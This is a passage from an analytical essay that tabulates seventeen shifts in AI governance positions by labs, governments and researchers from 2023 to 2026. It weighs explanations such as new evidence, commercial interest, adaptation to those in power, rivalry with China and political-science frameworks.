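Of these, the ban on Chinese-owned customers is the most expensive with a public estimate, but it serves Anthropic's policy on China more than a shared slowdown. Anthropic's work with the evaluators is the best evidence so far that the company means what it says about pacing. It had begun that work by November, and the evaluators may find things that embarrass the company while it is trying to sell shares.

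Google has given up less. Hassabis wants every leading laboratory to publish a safety report on each model, but in 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks after making the model publicly available. A 30-day wait before each release would be a sacrifice in an industry where a lead may last only a few months. Google could start waiting now, while the new body is still being planned, if it let an existing evaluator such as METR do the tests.

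## Which explanations fit the whole set of cases

The table lists seventeen shifts in the order the actors first made them public. The last column lists anything an actor gave up or risked, such as money, time or a job.

| Actor | First public step | From | To | Mind or personnel | Best-supported cause | Strongest rival explanation | Cost to the actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | March 2023 | Alignment research | Halt treaty | Mind | Failed research, then public concern | GPT-4's abilities | Admitted failure, risked losing donors |
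| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | Voluntary principles | Pause, later a prohibition | Mind | Failure of the voluntary approach | New models | Little |
| Hinton and Bengio | March to May 2023 | No demand for frontier rules | Regulation or research, later a prohibition | Mind | New models | Influence and a larger audience | Hinton left Google |
| France | November 2023 | Duties on general-purpose models | Code without penalties | Mind | Mistral | Parliament's stricter draft | None |
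| OpenAI | July 2024 | Licences and an inspectorate | National competition | Mind | Need for data centres | Departure of safety staff | None |
| US government | January 2025 | Reporting duties, new institutions | Voluntary testing, no global governance | Personnel | Election | Rivalry with China | Less information on training runs |
| Elon Musk | January 2025 | Early regulation | Service in a deregulating government, later tests between rivals | Mind | Politics and his own companies | Belief that nobody can stop AI | None |
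| Britain | February 2025 | Promised frontier law | Delay, with testing renamed "security" | Mind | Growth and relations with Washington | National security | None |
| European Commission | February 2025 | New AI duties | Fewer and later duties | Mind | Worries about growth | Missing standards | None |
| Dan Hendrycks | March 2025 | Global cooperation | Deterrence by sabotage | Mind | Political setbacks in the US | Co-authors' business interests | None known |
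| Meta | July 2025 | Best models open | Best models closed | Mind | Need for revenue | Safety | None |
| OpenAI | November 2025 | National competition | Shared limits | Mind | AI that does AI research | Wish to bind rivals too | Paused training, shelved a model |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Promise to pause alone | Compulsory tests, shared pacing | Mind | Cost of pausing alone, then AI that does AI research | Protecting its lead | Outside evaluators see its secrets |
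| US government | June 2026 | Voluntary testing | Brief export limits, accord, talks with China | Mind | New models' hacking abilities | Bargaining with China | Little |
| Demis Hassabis | July 2026 | International project and inspectorate | American standards body | Mind | Washington's dislike of new international bodies | Shorter timelines | None yet |
| France | September 2026 | Lighter rules | International tests before release | Mind | Break-ins | Slowing American rivals | None yet, though Mistral would face the tests |
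| Britain | October 2026 | Delay | Shared standards, possible new rules | Both | Break-ins | New prime minister | Little |

The same people were in charge before and after fifteen of these shifts. The exceptions are the American reversal of 2025 and, in part, Britain's renewed interest in safety in 2026, when a new prime minister kept the old AI minister. But people who changed their position did not necessarily change what they believed. Hassabis may still prefer an international laboratory and have asked for what he thought he could get. Meta is a borderline case of a changed position, because it changed what it published but kept asking governments for the same thing.

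### How the shifts cluster in time

If public events led people to change their positions, the shifts should cluster soon after those events. Ten of the seventeen shifts came in the six months after ChatGPT's release, the six months after Trump's election, or the time since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026. These periods cover about a third of the four years since ChatGPT's release, so about six shifts would fall into them by chance.

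The direction of the shifts is more informative. The three shifts after ChatGPT and the two after the break-in were all towards more control of AI, while the five after the election were all away from binding rules or international agreements. The test is still rough, because some of the shifts influenced each other and whoever picks the events already knows what followed them.

The break-in started fewer changes of position than its fame suggests. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government had already begun to change theirs, and Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Several of them increased their demands afterwards.

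Lobbying records give a separate check because they cover both companies that changed their positions and companies that didn't. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* finds that the number of AI lobbyists in Washington was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. By 2025 there were more than 3,500 AI lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, up more than 190% in a year. Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Anthropic registered to lobby for the first time that year.

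No such change followed Trump's election. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times count of more than 500 organisations lobbying in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier. Lobbying did increase in the summer of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount between July and September, and together 61% more than a year before. But the rise had begun before the break-in. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) reports that in the first half of the year OpenAI had already set a record and Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending.

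These records show when companies started lobbying on policy, but companies have to disclose only the subjects they lobby on, not what they ask for. OpenAI's filing for that summer lists safety oversight and protection from competition law when rivals share information. That matches its public requests, but the entry on safety oversight would look similar if OpenAI had been lobbying against it.

### Actors who stayed put

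A list of reversals can't show by itself what causes reversals, because the same events also reached people who did not move.

China's government is the most important of them. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, China called for AI to remain under human control, for all countries to have an equal right to develop it, and for governments to discuss a new international institution within the United Nations. China also opposed exclusive blocs and the use of technological advantages to hold others back. In July 2025, three days after the White House released its Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with its headquarters there. Li's plan is more detailed than the 2023 initiative, but its main requests are the same.

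China kept asking for the same things, but it did not sign every summit text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that it signed the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign at Seoul six months later and signed again in Paris. Someone who judged its position by summit texts alone would count two reversals in fifteen months.

ChatGPT may have helped bring about the initiative eleven months later, and it certainly led Beijing to regulate generative AI at home. Trump's election and DeepSeek's R1 made little difference to what China asked of other states. After the break-ins, China agreed to an incident channel with Washington, and Xi repeated the 2023 line about human control. He led China throughout, and its interests stayed the same. A UN process offers China many potential allies, and a norm against withholding technology would help it obtain chips. Chinese officials may have argued about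 this in private, where outsiders would not have seen it.

Yann LeCun is a useful comparison with Hinton and Bengio. ChatGPT did not impress him scientifically, and in January 2025 he interpreted R1 as a success for open models more than for China. He still doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence after he left Meta at the end of 2025, so pressure from his employer does not fully explain his position. But he has since founded a company building an alternative to language models, which gives him a new commercial reason to doubt them.

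LeCun's theory also makes his views hard to change, because he can treat each stronger language model as good engineering in a dead-end approach. Marc Andreessen switched parties but kept his position on AI, because neither his investments nor his distrust of regulators changed.

### Learning from evidence

New evidence explains the moves towards caution fairly well. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds when they saw what the new models could do, and MIRI had learned that its own research was failing. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could see AI taking over part of their own research.

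Learning explains the changes of 2024 and 2025 badly. Models kept improving, yet OpenAI, Britain, the Commission and the US government all moved away from controls. Deciding that the fears of 2023 were exaggerated would also count as learning, but they mostly talked about growth, electricity and China. The explanation also fails for LeCun and for France, which became less willing to regulate in the year after ChatGPT.

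In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies may keep their best data private, so this doesn't show that they ignore evidence. But citing less evidence makes it harder for others to check a company's claim that new evidence changed its mind.

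### Material interest

Self-interest predicts France's defence of Mistral, Meta's closed models, OpenAI's change of position in 2024 and Andreessen's consistency. It also fits Nvidia, whose spending on lobbying rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, according to Infobae. At the end of 2025, Nvidia won permission to sell a better chip to China.

Commercial interest is particularly good at predicting the details of companies' positions. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) studied the 10,068 comments that the White House received on its AI Action Plan, 45 of them in depth. Meta, which published its models at the time, opposed export controls on open weights. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". IBM, which sells technology to large organisations, asked for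 voluntary assessments and good documentation.

Self-interest explains less well the positions of MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and Hinton, who had little to gain, and Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have covered his own company. It is also too easy to apply. An analyst can find one commercial reason why OpenAI wanted licences in 2023 and another why it opposed them in 2025. Both may be true, but the analyst could also have found a reason if OpenAI had done the opposite.

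### Adaptation to those in power

Some actors needed something from the people in office. Britain wanted a technology deal, Hassabis wanted a body that Washington would accept, and Hendrycks wanted to be heard by a government that had lost interest in treaties. Adaptation predicts all three shifts, and it helps explain why Musk said so little about AI safety while he worked for Trump.

The explanation that companies changed their positions to match the US government's does not account for company leaders who asked for something the government had just refused. Altman revived the idea of an international agency at the summit where Kratsios rejected global governance, and Amodei asked for compulsory tests from an administration that preferred voluntary commitments. OpenAI's earlier turn towards competition does not fit the explanation either, because it came more than three months before the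 2024 US election.

For OpenAI in early 2025, the adaptation and interest explanations predict the same thing, because the company needed data centres and Trump could help it build them. Its letters to the White House are therefore not evidence for one explanation over the other. Carvão and colleagues have the same problem with all the comments they studied, since every commenter was writing to the same administration in the same few weeks.

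### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China is not the best-supported cause of any shift in the table, even though American companies and officials mention it constantly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes both parties using an arms-race argument against heavy regulation, citing the Democrat Chuck Schumer in 2023 and the Republican Ted Cruz later. Because the rivalry lasted the whole period, it can explain why American leaders always wanted to stay ahead, but not why they changed their other demands when they did.

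This explanation also doesn't fit the events of 2026. The Chinese model Kimi K3 came out that summer, yet by September Altman and Amodei wanted the industry to slow down and Trump had agreed to talks with Beijing.

Talk of a race often serves the speaker's interests, so it is hard to separate self-interest from sincere concern about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic as saying that many prominent people who promote the idea of a race "stand to benefit from it directly". Cases where trying to beat China costs the speaker money are the most useful for telling the two apart. Anthropic gave up revenue when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies, so its concern about China is probably more than a sales argument. Nvidia, by contrast, warned about Chinese competition while asking to sell chips to Chinese customers.

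The sacrifices listed in the table help only a little with such problems. MIRI, Hinton, OpenAI in 2026 and Anthropic made the clearest ones, each while moving towards caution. But removing restrictions saves a company money, so those who moved away from caution had fewer chances to show that they meant it.

### Sabatier and the American reversal

In *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), the political scientist Paul Sabatier proposed a way to study policy over a decade or more. He divided the beliefs of people in politics into three layers. The deep core is a person's basic values, which hardly ever change. The policy core is their general strategy in one field, including how far they think the government should intervene. Secondary aspects are details such as budgets and thresholds, which people give up first. Sabatier expected the core of a government programme to survive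 until something outside the field disturbed it, usually a new government or an economic shock.

The theory fits the United States well. Leaders of both parties shared the deep core belief that their country should stay ahead in AI. They disagreed on two policy core questions: whether Washington should impose duties on developers and whether it should work through international bodies. The US position on these questions changed when a new president took over. In 2026, under the same president, the changes were mostly secondary: a voluntary accord, a task force and a telephone line to Beijing.

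If Trump signed a law that let officials block a dangerous model, he would change the policy core without a change of government. Sabatier's defenders could reply that the break-ins were the outside shock, but AI companies caused the break-ins, so it would be odd to call them an outside event. The theory is hard to refute as long as its defenders can name the shock afterwards.

### Securitisation and the state laws

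In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde explain that an ordinary issue becomes a security issue when someone declares that it threatens the survival of something valuable and asks for exceptional measures. They treat this declaration as an act, like making a promise, because "by saying the words, something is done" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*). It succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts it.

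The campaign against state AI laws followed this pattern. Its supporters said that America's lead over China was at stake and asked Congress to suspend most state AI laws for ten years, an exceptional measure. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that when the super PAC Leading the Future attacked New York's RAISE Act, it said such laws would "open the door for China to win". The campaign was unusual in that companies invoked a threat to remove government powers, rather than a government invoking one to gain them.

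The White House, the Senate and Republican governors all heard the same argument about China. The White House accepted it, but the Senate did not. The theory focuses on what each audience wanted to protect. Trump's advisers cared most about the country's lead in AI, while Republican governors defended their right to make laws and Senator Marsha Blackburn defended Tennessee's musicians.

Stritzel (2007) objects that the theory is often too vague and has internal tensions. In the Senate vote, for example, the rules for budget bills and a dispute about broadband money also helped defeat the ban, and a theory about words and audiences does little to explain either.

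### Studies that compare many actors

Little systematic research follows the same actors over time, and most studies cover a single moment. Carvão and colleagues, for example, used a language model to sort 9,583 usable comments by type of author and outlook. A second model agreed with the first on the type of author in about 99% of cases and on outlook in about 85%, so small differences between groups could be classification errors. The data show what organisations wanted in March 2025, but not what they had wanted two years earlier.

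Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, does look for change. He began with 19 executives and investors and analysed two texts each by the seven who had written most about AI, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. He marked sentences that expressed or challenged an excessive trust in technology and calculated

score = weighted expressions of trust − weighted challenges to it,

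per thousand words. Five of the seven scored higher in their later text, and both the highest and the lowest scores came after ChatGPT.

This is weak evidence of a general shift. If each writer's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would have risen about 23% of the time. The score measures enthusiasm for AI, and an enthusiast can still want AI to be licensed. Altman's score rose steeply between two texts from 2024, and Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience. Musk and Hassabis are missing because neither had published a suitable text. Still, Pérez-Urbina chose the writers by a fixed rule, without first checking whether they had changed their minds, and few accounts of these reversals choose their cases that way.

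Companies' actions are harder to score than their statements. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) checks companies' public records against their pledges, item by item. IBM gets no credit for its internal attack tests, because there was no evidence that they covered misuse or national security. A company can also get credit without doing anything, as IBM does for watermarking because its main models don't produce images or sound.

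Another problem is that governments can mean different things by the same word. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which terms appear within 15 words of each other in official AI documents from 2023 to 2025. On their scale, 0 means that two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always do. The term most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in European texts (0.52), "robustness" in American ones (0.38) and "stability" in Chinese ones (0.24).

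The figures combine three years of documents, so they cannot show the American reversal. They do show why similar wording in a summit declaration is poor evidence that governments have moved closer together. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Britain's much-discussed renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute is hard to express in Chinese.
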